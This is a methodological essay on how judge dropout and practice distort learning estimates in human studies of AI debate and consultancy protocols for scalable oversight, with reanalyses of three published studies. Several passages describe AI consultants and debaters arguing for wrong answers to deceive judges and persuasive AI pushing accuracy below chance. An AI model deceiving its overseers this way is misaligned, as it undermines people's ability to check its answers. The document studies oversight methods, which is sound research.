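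Baltagi and Liu (2026) show in *The Mundlak Estimator in a Panel Data Model* that the equality may fail when a person's errors are correlated from one period to the next and the researcher models that correlation. A judge's errors would be correlated in this way if a good week tended to carry over into the next. In a logit model, adding the mean only approximates fixed effects.

Mundlak's device also reproduces the fixed-effects error when judges stay because of luck. In the case where every judge is 70% accurate and only those with at least seven right out of ten return, an ordinary random-intercept model correctly estimates no change in accuracy. Adding each judge's mean session number produces the false decline of 8.6 points, because the lucky judges have higher mean session numbers. The device therefore gives the right estimate when judges leave because of stable skill, while the ordinary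 model is right when they leave because of a recorded score. A large difference between the two estimates shows that staying was related to performance, but the researcher still has to find out whether skill or luck was responsible.

### When recorded scores explain who left

The ordinary model succeeds in the seven-out-of-ten case because the scores are missing at random in Rubin's sense. Hogan, Roy and Korkontzelou (2004), in *Handling drop-out in longitudinal studies*, give the general argument. The likelihood of what the researcher sees for one judge, the recorded scores and the departure, is an average over the scores that the judge might have got later:

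$$f(Y_{\text{obs}}, D) = \int f(Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})\,P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})\,dY_{\text{mis}}$$

If leaving depends only on the recorded scores, $P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}})$ is just $P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$. It doesn't vary with the missing scores, so it comes out of the integral:

$$f(Y_{\text{obs}}, D) = P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}})\,f(Y_{\text{obs}})$$

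The first factor describes leaving and the second describes performance. If they share no parameters, the researcher can maximise the second and ignore the first. Statisticians call such dropout *ignorable* because the researcher doesn't have to model it, but the analysis must still include every recorded score, even those of judges who left.

Suppose judges' scores are normally distributed in each of two sessions, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between sessions. The average judge scores 70% in session 1 and would score 73% in session 2, but only judges who score at least 70% in session 1 return. These stayers average 78% in session 1 and 77% in session 2. The pooled curve, which averages everyone present at each session, therefore rises by 7 points and the stayers' own scores fall by 1 point, although the true average gain is 3 points.

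A correct likelihood uses the relation between the two scores. Among the stayers, each extra point in session 1 goes with half a point in session 2, which gives the line

$$\hat a_{i2} = 73 + 0.5\,(a_{i1} - 70)$$

The leavers averaged 62% in session 1, so the line predicts 69% for them in session 2. The average of 77% and 69% is 73%, so the estimated gain is the correct 3 points. But no judge below 70% returned, so this prediction assumes the line stays straight below 70%, where there are no session 2 scores. In likelihood analysis with missing scores, the researcher has to model the variances and correlations correctly, as well as the average trend.

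The estimate changes if judges leave for a different reason. Suppose half the judges at every session 1 score leave, and those who return would score 4 points higher in session 2 than those with the same score who left. The stayers' line is then 2 points too high everywhere, and the model estimates a gain of 5 points instead of 3, though it fits the recorded scores just as well. The false gain of 1.2 points in the 80% and 60% example arises the same way, because judges there leave according to their true skill, which a 24-question score only partly reflects.

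### How the choice of sessions changes the estimate

Mixed models can also give unstable answers about how much people differ in learning rate. In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported that students in 27 datasets from educational software differed a lot in what they knew at the start but learned at nearly the same rate. The typical student needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80% accuracy. This number differed by only about one attempt between the slower and faster quarters of learners, but by nine for the equivalent difference in starting knowledge.

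Their model adds a random slope for each student to the additive factor model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,t$$

Here $\delta$ is the average learning rate, $\delta_i$ is student $i$'s difference from it, and $\gamma_k$ is the difference for skill $k$. The claim was based on how much $\delta_i$ varied across students.

Hansol Lee and colleagues obtained 26 of the 27 datasets, with 1.3 million attempts by about 7,000 students, and closely reproduced the original results. They then changed only which attempts went into the model. In one test, they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. This was possible for 20 datasets, because three had no sequences longer than ten attempts and three others had too little information for a stable fit. In another test, they fitted the model separately to sequences of up to ten attempts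 and to longer ones, which worked in nine datasets.

| Estimate | First ten attempts compared with all attempts | Short sequences compared with long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of starting levels | 1.5% lower | About the same |
| Spread of learning rates | 118% higher | 233% higher |
| Average learning rate | 18% higher | 0.12 log-odds per attempt higher |

These are medians across datasets, and some of the percentages are large partly because the original spread was close to zero. Both the spread of learning rates and the average rate rose in 18 of the 20 datasets with the ten-attempt limit, and both were higher for short sequences in all nine datasets with separate fits. The difference of 0.12 is larger than the typical learning rate in the original study, 0.09. In one middle-school geometry dataset, the average rate was 0.284 in short sequences and 0.127 in long ones.

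Long sequences had so much influence because they supplied most of the data. In one online course, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the attempts. The spread of learning rates also tended to rise more in datasets where the limit removed more attempts.

*Curved learning* could explain these results. If people improve quickly at first and then level off, a straight line fitted to ten attempts is steep and one fitted to 300 is nearly flat, even for the same person. People who learned quickly at first would then look slow in the full data because they practised for a long time. *Selective practice* is a rival explanation, because a mastery rule can leave slow learners with the longest sequences. Lee and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations, and they add that short records may contain too little information to estimate individual rates well.

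The separate fits can't resolve this either, because under a mastery rule short sequences can slope steeply upward even if nobody learns, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. It would help to compare the first ten attempts of people who later stopped with the first ten of people who continued well past ten, since both groups would be at the same stage of practice.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, used the same model on more than 15,000 students in six mathematics topics and again found small differences in learning rate. The larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because they fitted the same straight lines to records whose length depended on the software and the students. Hansol Lee and colleagues show that the existing estimates can't be used to tell whether students learn at similar or very different rates.

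An oversight researcher faces the same choice when some judges attend three sessions and others attend ten. The researcher can easily fit the model twice, once to all sessions and once to each judge's first three. If the two estimated learning rates differ substantially, a single number for "how fast judges learn" is misleading, whichever explanation is correct.

### Weighting the judges who remain

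In *inverse-probability weighting*, the researcher models who stays, then gives each remaining judge extra weight to represent similar judges who left. The study with 50 strong and 50 weak judges illustrates the steps.

The researcher starts by estimating each type's chance of returning after each session. Of the strong judges, 40 of 50 return after session 1 and 32 of those 40 return after session 2. For weak judges, the numbers are 20 of 50 and 8 of 20. Multiplying the chances gives the probability of still being there in session 3:

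$$\text{strong: } \frac{40}{50}\times\frac{32}{40} = 0.64 \qquad \text{weak: } \frac{20}{50}\times\frac{8}{20} = 0.16$$

Each judge's weight is one divided by that probability. A strong judge gets 50/32, or 1.56, and a weak judge gets 50/8, or 6.25. The 32 strong judges now count as 50 people and so do the 8 weak ones, so the weighted mean for session 3 is

$$\frac{32 \times 1.5625 \times 80\% + 8 \times 6.25 \times 60\%}{100} = 70\%$$

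The same steps give 70% for session 2, and the false rise disappears. In a real study, the researcher would usually estimate the chance of returning with a logistic regression on earlier scores, pay, time taken and any other recorded variables.

Hogan and colleagues list three conditions for weighting. Leaving must not depend on present or future scores, given what the researcher has recorded so far. Every kind of judge must have some chance of staying, and the model of leaving must be correct. Unlike a likelihood analysis, weighting doesn't require the researcher to specify the full distribution of scores. It also makes it easy to use information that predicts leaving but doesn't belong in the learning curve, such as a judge's rating of their own understanding.

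Weighting removes all the distortion in the example because the researcher knows which judges are weak. Suppose an entry test classifies only 80% of each group correctly. The "strong" label covers 40 strong and 10 weak judges, and the "weak" label covers 10 strong and 40 weak ones. By session 3, about 27 judges labelled "strong" remain and average 78.8%, while about 13 labelled "weak" remain and average 70%. Weighting each labelled group back to its original 50 judges gives a mean of 74.4%. The unweighted mean was 76% and the true mean is 70%, so weighting by this test removes only about a quarter of the distortion.

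Weighting also makes the estimate less precise when few weak judges stay. Each of the eight remaining weak judges stands for more than six people, so if one of them scores 20 points too high by luck, the estimate rises by 1.25 points, compared with 0.5 without weights. The weighted mean of these 40 judges is about as precise as an ordinary mean of 26. If only one weak judge remained, that person would count as 50. If none remained, as after a strict cut-off, weighting could not correct for their absence.

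*Modeling competence development in the presence of selection bias* (2018) compares seven ways of handling missing data for 13,417 German students whose mathematical competence researchers followed for three years. Even with this large sample, weighting performed rather poorly for growth curves. That doesn't rule out weighting for judges, but it is a good reason to report a likelihood estimate as well. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches and need only one of their models to be right, either the one for scores or the one for leaving, but they don't solve informative dropout.

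### Modelling the departures

To allow for informative dropout, a researcher has to assume something about how leaving relates to the scores that nobody saw. James Heckman's *selection model* from 1979 does this with two equations, one for performance and one for staying:

$$a_i = x_i'\beta + U_i, \qquad \text{judge } i \text{ stays if } z_i'\gamma + V_i \ge 0$$

Let $U_i$ and $V_i$ be the unmeasured influences on a judge's performance and on whether the judge stays. Among judges who stay, average performance is $x_i'\beta + E(U_i \mid V_i \ge -z_i'\gamma)$. The last term is zero if $U_i$ and $V_i$ are unrelated, and positive if careful people are both more accurate and more likely to return. Heckman's method estimates this term and removes it.

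A credible estimate usually needs a variable in $z_i$ that affects staying but has no direct effect on accuracy, and such variables are hard to find. David Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, looked for one when studying whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, raised wages. He had data from a randomised trial, but wages are observed only for people with jobs. Education, criminal record and earlier work all predicted who had a job, but each could plausibly affect wages too. A judge's experience with similar tasks would be unsuitable for the same reason. A random fault in the booking system would be a better candidate.

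Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop‐Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, built a selection model for repeated measurements. It joins a normal model of the scores to a logistic model of the chance $h_{it}$ that a judge leaves just before session $t$. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \psi_0 + \psi_1 a_{i,t-1} + \psi_2 a_{it}$$

If $\psi_2$ is zero, leaving depends only on the previous score, and the missing scores are missing at random. Otherwise the dropout is informative. Because $a_{it}$ is missing for exactly the judges who leave, it is not obvious how anyone can estimate $\psi_2$.

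The estimate comes from the shape of the scores that remain. If we assume the complete scores would be normally distributed and the observed ones have too few low values, the model implies that low scorers left. But scores that were never normal could have the same shape without any informative dropout, and, as Hogan and colleagues point out, researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the data. This is a problem for judge accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. In a pool of good judges, that limit compresses the upper end of the distribution, so a researcher who assumes normality might wrongly conclude that the best judges had quit.

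Diggle and Kenward found evidence of informative dropout in all three of their examples, two on cows' milk and one on a depression trial. Their method also removed the bias in simulations, but those simulations used the kind of informative dropout that the method assumes, so we learn little from them about how it performs when its assumptions are wrong.

A *joint model*, which statisticians also call a shared-parameter model, links leaving to a judge's underlying traits:

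$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \psi_0 + \psi_1 u_i + \psi_2 v_i$$

The model allows weak judges and slow learners to be more likely to leave. It therefore suits the 80% and 60% example much better than an ordinary mixed model does, because leaving in that example depends on stable skill. But it assumes that two judges with the same skill and learning rate are equally likely to leave whatever their latest scores, so it doesn't account for a judge who quits in frustration after an unlucky day. It also estimates a learning rate for judges who left after one session, which it can do only by relying on the assumed distribution of skill and learning rate.

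*Pattern-mixture models* put the guesswork in plain view. The researcher groups judges by when they left, estimates each group's results, and averages the groups in proportion to their original size. In the 80% and 60% example, the 40 judges who left after session 1 averaged 65%, the 20 who left after session 2 averaged 68%, and the 40 who finished averaged 76%. If the leavers would each have changed by $g$ points by session 3, the average for all recruits would have been

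$$0.4(65+g) + 0.2(68+g) + 0.4(76) = 70 + 0.6g$$

The answer is 70% if the leavers would not have changed, 71.8% if they would have gained 3 points, and 68.2% if they would have lost 3 points. The researcher cannot tell from the recorded scores which value of $g$ is right. The researcher could extend the trend of the group that attended twice, but the larger group attended only once and has no trend to extend. Readers can at least see the assumption and replace it, which is much harder with $\psi_2$ in the Diggle–Kenward model.

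Verbeke and Molenberghs argue that because nobody can verify that scores are missing at random, analysts of clinical trials should routinely vary that assumption and show how the conclusions change. For a small judge study, reporting the result for several values of $g$ is probably more useful than fitting an elaborate model of why judges quit.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher can also avoid modelling the judges who left and instead calculate bounds from the lowest and highest scores they could have had. In the example, 40 of the original 100 judges remain in session 3 and score 76%. If the other 60 had stayed and got everything wrong, the full pool would have averaged 0.4 × 76%, or 30.4%. If they had got everything right, it would have averaged 90.4%. Apart from sampling error, the full pool's true average must lie between these figures.

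The interval is 60 points wide because 60% of the judges are missing and their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A study that lost a tenth of its judges would have an interval 10 points wide. If each question has two possible answers, it may be reasonable to assume that the judges who left would do no worse than chance, which raises the lower bound to 60.4% (0.4 × 76% + 0.6 × 50%). The assumption can fail, because a persuasive AI system arguing for the wrong answer can push a judge's accuracy below 50%.

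Even with the higher floor, these bounds are too wide to show whether the judges improved. The hundred judges averaged 70% in session 1, so the change by session 3 could be anything from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 20.4. Assuming also that the leavers would have done no better than the stayers reduces the largest possible gain to 6 points, but a loss is still possible. With only 40 judges remaining, stronger assumptions are needed to tell whether the original hundred would have improved on average.

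David Lee got similarly wide results when he applied worst-case bounds to Job Corps. Four years after the trial began, more than 40% of participants had no job and so no recorded wage. The programme's effect on log wages could have been anywhere from −0.75 to +0.80, a range that includes implausibly large effects in both directions.

### Trimming bounds

His alternative gives much narrower bounds when comparing two randomly assigned groups. Suppose a researcher assigns 100 judges to debate and 100 to consultancy and measures how much each judge improves. Eighty finish in the debate group, with an average gain of 6 points, and 60 finish in the consultancy group, with an average gain of 3.

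The extra finishers in the debate group are the problem. If everyone who would finish consultancy would also finish debate, then 60 of the 80 would have finished under either protocol and the other 20 finished only because they got debate. The share to remove is the difference in retention divided by the higher retention rate:

$$p = \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.80} = 25\%$$

The researcher can't identify those 20 people, but can calculate the result as if they had the largest gains and again as if they had the smallest. If 20 of the debate finishers gained 12 points, 40 gained 6 and 20 gained nothing, removing the 20 with the largest gains leaves an average of 4 points, and removing the 20 with the smallest leaves 8. The average gain in consultancy was 3 points, so debate produces between 1 and 5 points more learning. That range applies only to judges who would finish under both protocols.

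The width of the bounds depends on the difference between the two retention rates and on how much the results vary, so the bounds can be narrow even when most data are missing. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, about 54% of wages were missing, but nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs. Lee could therefore put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, before allowing for sampling error.

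This precision depends heavily on the assumption that treatment shifts everyone's retention probability in the same direction, which statisticians call *monotonicity*. If debate drove away judges who dislike long transcripts, and consultancy drove away an equal share who dislike asking questions, the trimming share would be zero but the groups still wouldn't be comparable. In Development Impact's simulations, trimming bounds contained the true effect when fast improvers were more likely to leave the treatment group, but missed it when treatment made some people leave and others stay. Researchers can look for violations by comparing the entry-test scores of the finishers in each group, although similar scores don't prove that the assumption holds.

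Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used trimming bounds in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, an October 2026 study of people judging AI-generated falsehoods. They randomly assigned American adults on Prolific to one of five briefings. The longest explained 13 types of persuasion strategy, gave practice in spotting them, and warned that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false. Participants then rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

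The full briefing raised this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. Of the 169 participants that the analysis counted as entering each group, only 145 finished in the full-briefing group, compared with 155 in the no-briefing group. Those who got through the longer material may have been more patient or motivated, which could have produced the apparent benefit.

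Guo and colleagues assumed that a briefing could only discourage people from finishing. They therefore removed ten of the 155 finishers in the group without a briefing, once taking out the highest scorers and once the lowest. The briefing's effect ranged from +0.05 to +0.43. When they instead compared the briefed group with a group that got only the warning about persuasive style, where 155 of 169 also finished, the effect ranged from +0.12 to +0.50.

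On that assumption, the difference in dropout alone can't turn the measured benefit into a harm, but chance could. With sampling error included, the 95% intervals ran from −0.28 to +0.76 and from −0.20 to +0.82, so the study doesn't establish an average benefit. The assumption is plausible because most people who quit did so on the briefing pages, although the practice exercises might have kept a few who would otherwise have quit out of boredom. Guo and colleagues couldn't use demographics to narrow the bounds, since 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had returned the task on Prolific, which hides their details.

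Worst-case bounds on the same comparison would be about 2.7 points wide instead of 0.38, because the outcome can range from −6 to +6 and both groups lost people. But they would cover everyone who entered, while the trimming bounds exclude anyone the full briefing would have driven away. Those excluded people matter to a team that plans to require the training for all its judges.

### Choosing a method

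Diggle, Farewell and Henderson (2007), in *Longitudinal data with dropout*, argue that researchers have given too little attention to what they want to estimate before choosing a technique. The table lists each method's main assumption and the quantity it estimates.

| Method | Main assumption | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model without Mundlak's device | Recorded scores explain who left, and the model of scores is correct | Learning among all recruits, had they continued |
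| Random intercepts with Mundlak's device | Leaving may depend on stable skill, but not on luck or learning rate | Learning among judges who attended at least twice, mostly those with long records |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Recorded information explains who left, and every kind of judge might have stayed | Accuracy or learning among all recruits |
| Selection model | The assumed distribution of scores and the formula for leaving are both correct | Accuracy or learning among all recruits |
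| Joint model | Leaving depends on skill and learning rate, but not on luck in a session | Learning among all recruits |
| Pattern-mixture model | The researcher's guess about the leavers' later scores is correct | Accuracy or learning among all recruits |
| Worst-case bounds | Missing scores lie within a stated range | A range for the accuracy of all recruits |
| Trimming bounds | Assignment is random, and treatment moves everyone's chance of staying in the same direction | A range for the treatment's effect on judges who would stay in either group |

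## What existing studies show about judge learning

Three of the debate studies introduced earlier brought the same people back to judge many times. Michael and colleagues worked with staff and students at New York University from February to August 2023, Khan and colleagues with contractors for about eleven weeks, and Rahman and colleagues with Prolific workers in two phases. All three studies tested whether debate works better than consultancy, and none of their main analyses accounts for how many judgments a judge had already made, so they offer little direct evidence about learning. But the judges gained experience during the studies, which could have distorted the comparison between protocols, and some published numbers put an upper limit on how much the judges can have learned.

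### Debates at New York University

Michael and colleagues used human debaters as stand-ins for very capable AI systems. As in the study by Khan and colleagues, only the debaters had read the story. The same 19 people debated and judged: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

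These judges were well placed to improve with practice. The researchers showed them the right answer after every judgment so that they would notice their mistakes and change their approach. A leaderboard ranked them by average score, and at regular meetings the group went over the debates that had gone wrong.

Measuring how much the judges learned is difficult because many other things changed during the study. The researchers added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. They hired different people in the spring and summer as availability changed, and some participants worked much faster than others. The debaters were also practising, so a judge in August probably faced more skilful debaters, both honest and dishonest, than a judge in February. A curve of accuracy by month would combine the effects of these changes with the judges' learning.

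Even a judge's experience is hard to measure. Members of the research team had tried out the protocol on one another before the main study, so their first recorded judgments weren't their first. Participants also spent part of their time debating, and someone who has argued for a wrong answer presumably gets better at recognising how others do it. A count of recorded judgments would leave out both kinds of experience.

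The average also depends heavily on the two most accurate judges, who were right in all 36 of the debates they judged, almost a quarter of the total. Without them, accuracy in debate would have been about 79%. Removing the two best judges from any group lowers its average, and some of their record must be luck. But if those two had judged only in the spring, before consultancy began, their absence later could have produced much of the gap between the protocols.

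### Adjusting for judges but not for experience

Michael and colleagues knew that different people had judged under different conditions, so they fitted a mixed model with random effects for judges:

$$\log\frac{p_{sj}}{1-p_{sj}} = \beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + v_{sj}$$

Here $p_{sj}$ is the probability that judge $j$ is right in setting $s$, which is debate or consultancy with either human or AI experts. The term $\beta_s$ is the average effect of the setting, $u_j$ is the judge's general skill, and $v_{sj}$ is any strength or weakness of the judge specific to that setting.

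The estimated effect of human consultancy relative to human debate was −0.7 (p = 0.0487). With the estimated intercept of 1.8, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy. This gap is about as large as in the raw data, so it doesn't seem to come from better judges having done more of the debates.

This check can't correct for experience, because $u_j$ is a single number for the whole study. A judge who was right 70% of the time in February and 90% in August gets one skill level somewhere in between. Consultancy began four months after debate, so a judge's consultancies came later, on average, than their debates. The model's estimate of the consultancy effect therefore includes any effect of that delay.

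General practice would make consultancy look too good. Suppose judges get better at questioning people and weighing quotations, which raises their accuracy by 1 point a month under either protocol. If they spread their debates evenly from February to August and their consultancies evenly from June to August, the average consultancy would take place two months after the average debate. The extra practice would give judges a 2-point advantage in consultancy, so debate's measured lead of 10 points would be 12 at equal experience.

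Practice with one protocol could have the opposite effect. If all 19 people had judged equally often, each would have judged about eight debates and five consultancies, so the average debate would have come after 3.5 earlier debates and the average consultancy after two earlier consultancies. If each judgment made a judge 2 points better at that protocol only, practice would give debate a 3-point advantage, and the gap at equal experience would be 7 points.

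The second bias seems somewhat more likely to me­asure up to what the researchers observed.

By the time the regular meetings began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were new to consultancy. They also had more room to improve at consultancy. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the debate average and 18.5 points above the consultancy average. In 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and judges can plausibly learn to get such evidence.

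On the other hand, the meetings dealt mostly with consultancy and AI debaters, so judges got extra coaching in the protocol they knew least. One tip was to ask the consultant for evidence against the other answer, which makes it harder for them to reply that the story contains nothing relevant. But the consultants also attended and picked up tips on how to deceive. The published averages don't show which side gained more.

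The uncertainty matters because the result is only just significant. A p-value of 0.0487 implies a standard error of about 0.36 for the estimate of −0.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to just below zero. Even a small bias in favour of debate would make the adjusted result non-significant.

Michael and colleagues released their data, but a reanalysis could detect only very large learning effects. With eight debates per judge, comparing each judge's first four with their last four would estimate the average change with a standard error of about 6 points. The confidence interval would extend about 12 points in either direction, more than the 8.5 points the average judge could have gained.

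### Ten batches of questions

Khan and colleagues collected far more judgments per person. After training and selecting their 21 judges, they ran seven pilot experiments over five weeks, then the main test, then two more experiments. They assigned every batch of questions to all the judges, so full attendance would mean 21 judgments per question. The second-to-last column compares the actual number with that maximum.

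| Start | Questions | Judgments | Share of maximum | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 32 | 567 | 84% | First test, with GPT-4 as the expert |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | 45% | GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of several arguments |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | 51% | A prompt that encouraged more conflict |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | 100% | Debaters revised their arguments after criticism; no consultancy |
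| 30 November | 32 | 578 | 86% | Short arguments compared with long ones |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | 95% | Equal transcript lengths for debate and consultancy |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | 72% | Only interactive protocols |
| 20 December | 47 | 953 | 97% | Main test |
| 10 January | 24 | 480 | 95% | No transcript at all |
| 12 January | 32 | 519 | 77% | Weaker AI models as experts |

Six of the seven pilots have fewer judgments than the maximum, and Khan and colleagues do not explain whose are missing. The batches of 15 and 16 November together have 322 judgments, close to the 336 that one full batch of that size would produce, so the researchers may have divided the judges between the two. In other batches, some judges may have been away, or many may have skipped a few questions. These possibilities would affect a pooled curve differently. The last batch, for instance, is missing 153 judgments,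 roughly the work of five judges. If five weaker-than-average judges were absent, the average would rise, but if everyone skipped seven questions, there would be no composition effect.

This problem is much smaller in the main test, where only 34 of 987 possible judgments are missing. Even if all 34 belonged to judges who were 20 points less accurate than the rest, the average accuracy would be less than 1 point too high.

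The judges were also very experienced by then, having answered an average of about 160 questions each, 48 in training and selection and about 112 in the pilots. The 88% accuracy in debate therefore comes from contractors who had passed a selection round and done the task for weeks. A team that recruits new judges and starts measuring on the first day should probably expect lower accuracy, although it's unclear how much of the difference would come from practice rather than selection.

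### Signs that the contractors learned little

Accuracy in non-interactive debates ranged from 86% to 92%, which makes large gains unlikely, although the range can't be read as a learning curve. The debaters generally became more persuasive as the pilots went on, and in the same paper's tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. If human judges respond the same way, better debaters and more practice should both have raised accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, so the judges probably didn't improve much at judging debates after their training, unless later questions were harder or the judges were getting tired.

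The judges may not have had much room to improve. In earlier research, people who could read the full story answered 89% of such questions correctly, and Khan and colleagues expected a somewhat higher figure for their stricter selection of questions. The judges had also received no feedback since their training. These results are therefore weak evidence about judges who start at 60% accuracy or who find out after each question whether they were right.

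The batches provide some evidence on whether practice could reverse the ranking of the protocols. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, from early November to the main test. If judges had been learning consultancy quickly, the gap should eventually have closed. However, the researchers were making their consultants more persuasive over the same period, which would have kept consultancy accuracy down even if judges were improving at it.

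A plot of accuracy by date would be misleading, as the January experiments show. In the last batch, Khan and colleagues replaced the experts with weaker AI models, and debate accuracy fell below its level in every GPT-4 experiment. Someone who saw only the monthly averages might think the judges had become tired or careless after two months.

In the batch before that, the judges chose between the two answers without any transcript and were right 60% of the time. With 480 judgments, that is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The right answers may have sounded more plausible, and the judges may also have learned, over about 200 earlier questions, what kind of answer the question writers tended to mark as correct. That would count as within-judge learning, but it would not help on any other set of questions. The researchers measured this only once, near the end, so there is no earlier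 score to compare it with.

The difference in accuracy between the two studies is weak evidence of judge learning. Both used hard questions from the same collection of stories, and judges of AI debates were right 78% of the time at New York University, where they were new to AI debaters, and 88% in the main test with the contractors. But the contractors had already reached at least 86% in their first pilot, when the debater was also a GPT-4 model without any selection among arguments. By then they had answered only the 48 training and selection questions. Other differences could easily explain the gap. The contractors always read three rounds of argument, whereas the New York judges could stop after one, and the researchers had already removed the contractors who seemed weakest.

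### A test of learning in the main experiment

The dataset from Khan and colleagues' main test is the most promising of these for measuring learning. Each judge answered the 47 questions in a different random order over four weeks, so the questions in the second half were no harder, on average, than those in the first. Almost no judgments are missing, and the researchers kept the same AI model throughout, removed no judges, and varied which questions each judge answered under each protocol.

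A researcher could therefore compare each judge's first 23 or so answers with the rest. At an overall accuracy of 83%, the average change would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the comparison would probably detect a gain of 7 points but not one of 3. The paper reports accuracy by protocol, by judge and by question, but not by position in the sequence.

Such a comparison would measure only late learning, since the judges had already made about 160 judgments. Their earliest answers are less useful for measuring learning, because the switch from easier to harder questions after the first week would probably lower accuracy even if the judges were learning fast.

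### Why dropout could affect consultancy more

Both studies found signs that judges' accuracy varied more in some forms of consultancy than in debate. Khan and colleagues attribute this to consultancies in which the AI argued for the wrong answer, because some judges saw through the argument and others rarely did. In the New York University study, the statistical model's estimates for AI consultancy imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97%.

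These estimates are rough. The New York figure comes from 76 consultancies, and each contractor judged only about 11 dishonest consultancies in the main test. If a judge is right 65% of the time, their score over 11 judgments will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so some of the apparent difference in skill is noise.

If the difference is partly real, the same departures would change the two protocols' curves by different amounts. Suppose a fifth of the judges quit, and these judges were 5 points less accurate than the others in debate and 25 points less accurate in consultancy. The debate average then rises by 1 point and the consultancy average by 5. A 10-point advantage for debate shrinks to 6 points, which looks like judges slowly getting better at consultancy even though none of them has learned anything.

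### Selection between consultancy and debate

Rahman and colleagues shortlisted 158 of the 650 people who completed a survey. From these they chose 68 to judge the consultancies, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They then picked 51 of the 68 to judge the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Consultancy came before debate in the study, although the flowchart shows them as parallel branches. This order makes the difference in experience larger than the averages of 6.6 consultancy tasks and 8.8 debate tasks suggest. The average consultancy came after about three earlier tasks, while the average debate came after about ten, including the consultancies. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and they were also a selected group.

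Selection alone probably can't explain the 10-point advantage for debate. A quarter of the judges didn't go on to the debates. If everyone did the same number of tasks, those judges would need to have been 40 points less accurate than the others for their departure to raise the average by 10 points. A more plausible gap of 10 points would raise it by 2.5. The researchers could remove the effect of this dropout by recalculating consultancy accuracy for only the 51 people who judged both formats.

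Practice is harder to rule out. For practice to explain the whole gap, each of the roughly eight extra tasks would have to add about 1.3 points. At that rate, a typical judge's accuracy should have risen by about 7 points between the first and last consultancy, and by about 10 between the first and last debate. The researchers could check this in their existing data. A flat trend within both phases would make practice an unlikely explanation, provided the claims didn't get harder.

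The judges also recorded an answer before getting any help from the AI, which provides a partial check. These first answers were right 61.4% of the time in the consultancy phase and 63.2% in the debate phase. The table compares the two protocols by final accuracy and by how much accuracy changed after the judge talked to the AI.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's lead in final accuracy | Debate's lead in improvement |
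|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% | 10.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% to 56.0% | 64.2% to 71.1% | 15.1 points | 14.3 points |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% to 64.3% | 62.0% to 69.0% | 4.7 points | 2.0 points |

Subtracting the judges' first answers removes differences in what they already knew and in how easy the claims were to judge without help. Debate's overall lead falls only slightly, from 10.1 to 8.3 points. Among sceptical judges, the lead falls by more than half from 4.7 points, which was already not statistically significant.

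But the first answers measure what people know about COVID-19, not how well they can question an AI system or spot a misleading citation, which are skills judges might learn over several consultancies. The subtraction therefore can't show whether the judges had become better at using the AI by the time the debates began. Debate probably helped these judges more than consultancy, but the size of its advantage is less certain than the headline comparison suggests.

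### Filtering out whole tasks

Rahman and colleagues also removed incomplete tasks and tasks that a judge had finished abnormally fast, leaving 448 tasks of each kind. This is sensible quality control, since someone who clicks through three rounds of argument in a minute hasn't really judged them. But it creates another kind of attrition for a learning curve, because some of a judge's work is missing even though the judge stayed in the study.

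Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when they read carefully and 50% when they rush. They rush through 5% of their early tasks and 25% of their late ones because they are getting bored, so their true accuracy falls from 69% to 65%. If the researcher deletes all the rushed tasks, measured accuracy stays at 70% and the decline is hidden. Judges also get faster with practice, so a filter based on a fixed minimum time might remove some of their best work instead. To tell which has happened, a reader would need to know how many tasks the filter removed at each point in the sequence.

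Judge fixed effects wouldn't solve this, because the missing tasks belong to judges who are still present. A researcher could report the curve with and without the filter. If the two curves have the same slope, the filter probably distorts the estimate of learning very little.

### Comparing beginners with people who report experience

Single-session studies, such as the one by Carro, Mester and colleagues, avoid dropout between sessions, but each judge gets only one score. Researchers can look for learning in such data by asking judges about their past experience and comparing experienced judges with inexperienced ones. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience with AI tools such as ChatGPT from 0 to 100, and controlled for familiarity with language models in their regressions. Using the ratings as a control is reasonable, but interpreting the difference between high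 and low scorers as the effect of practice would be much riskier.

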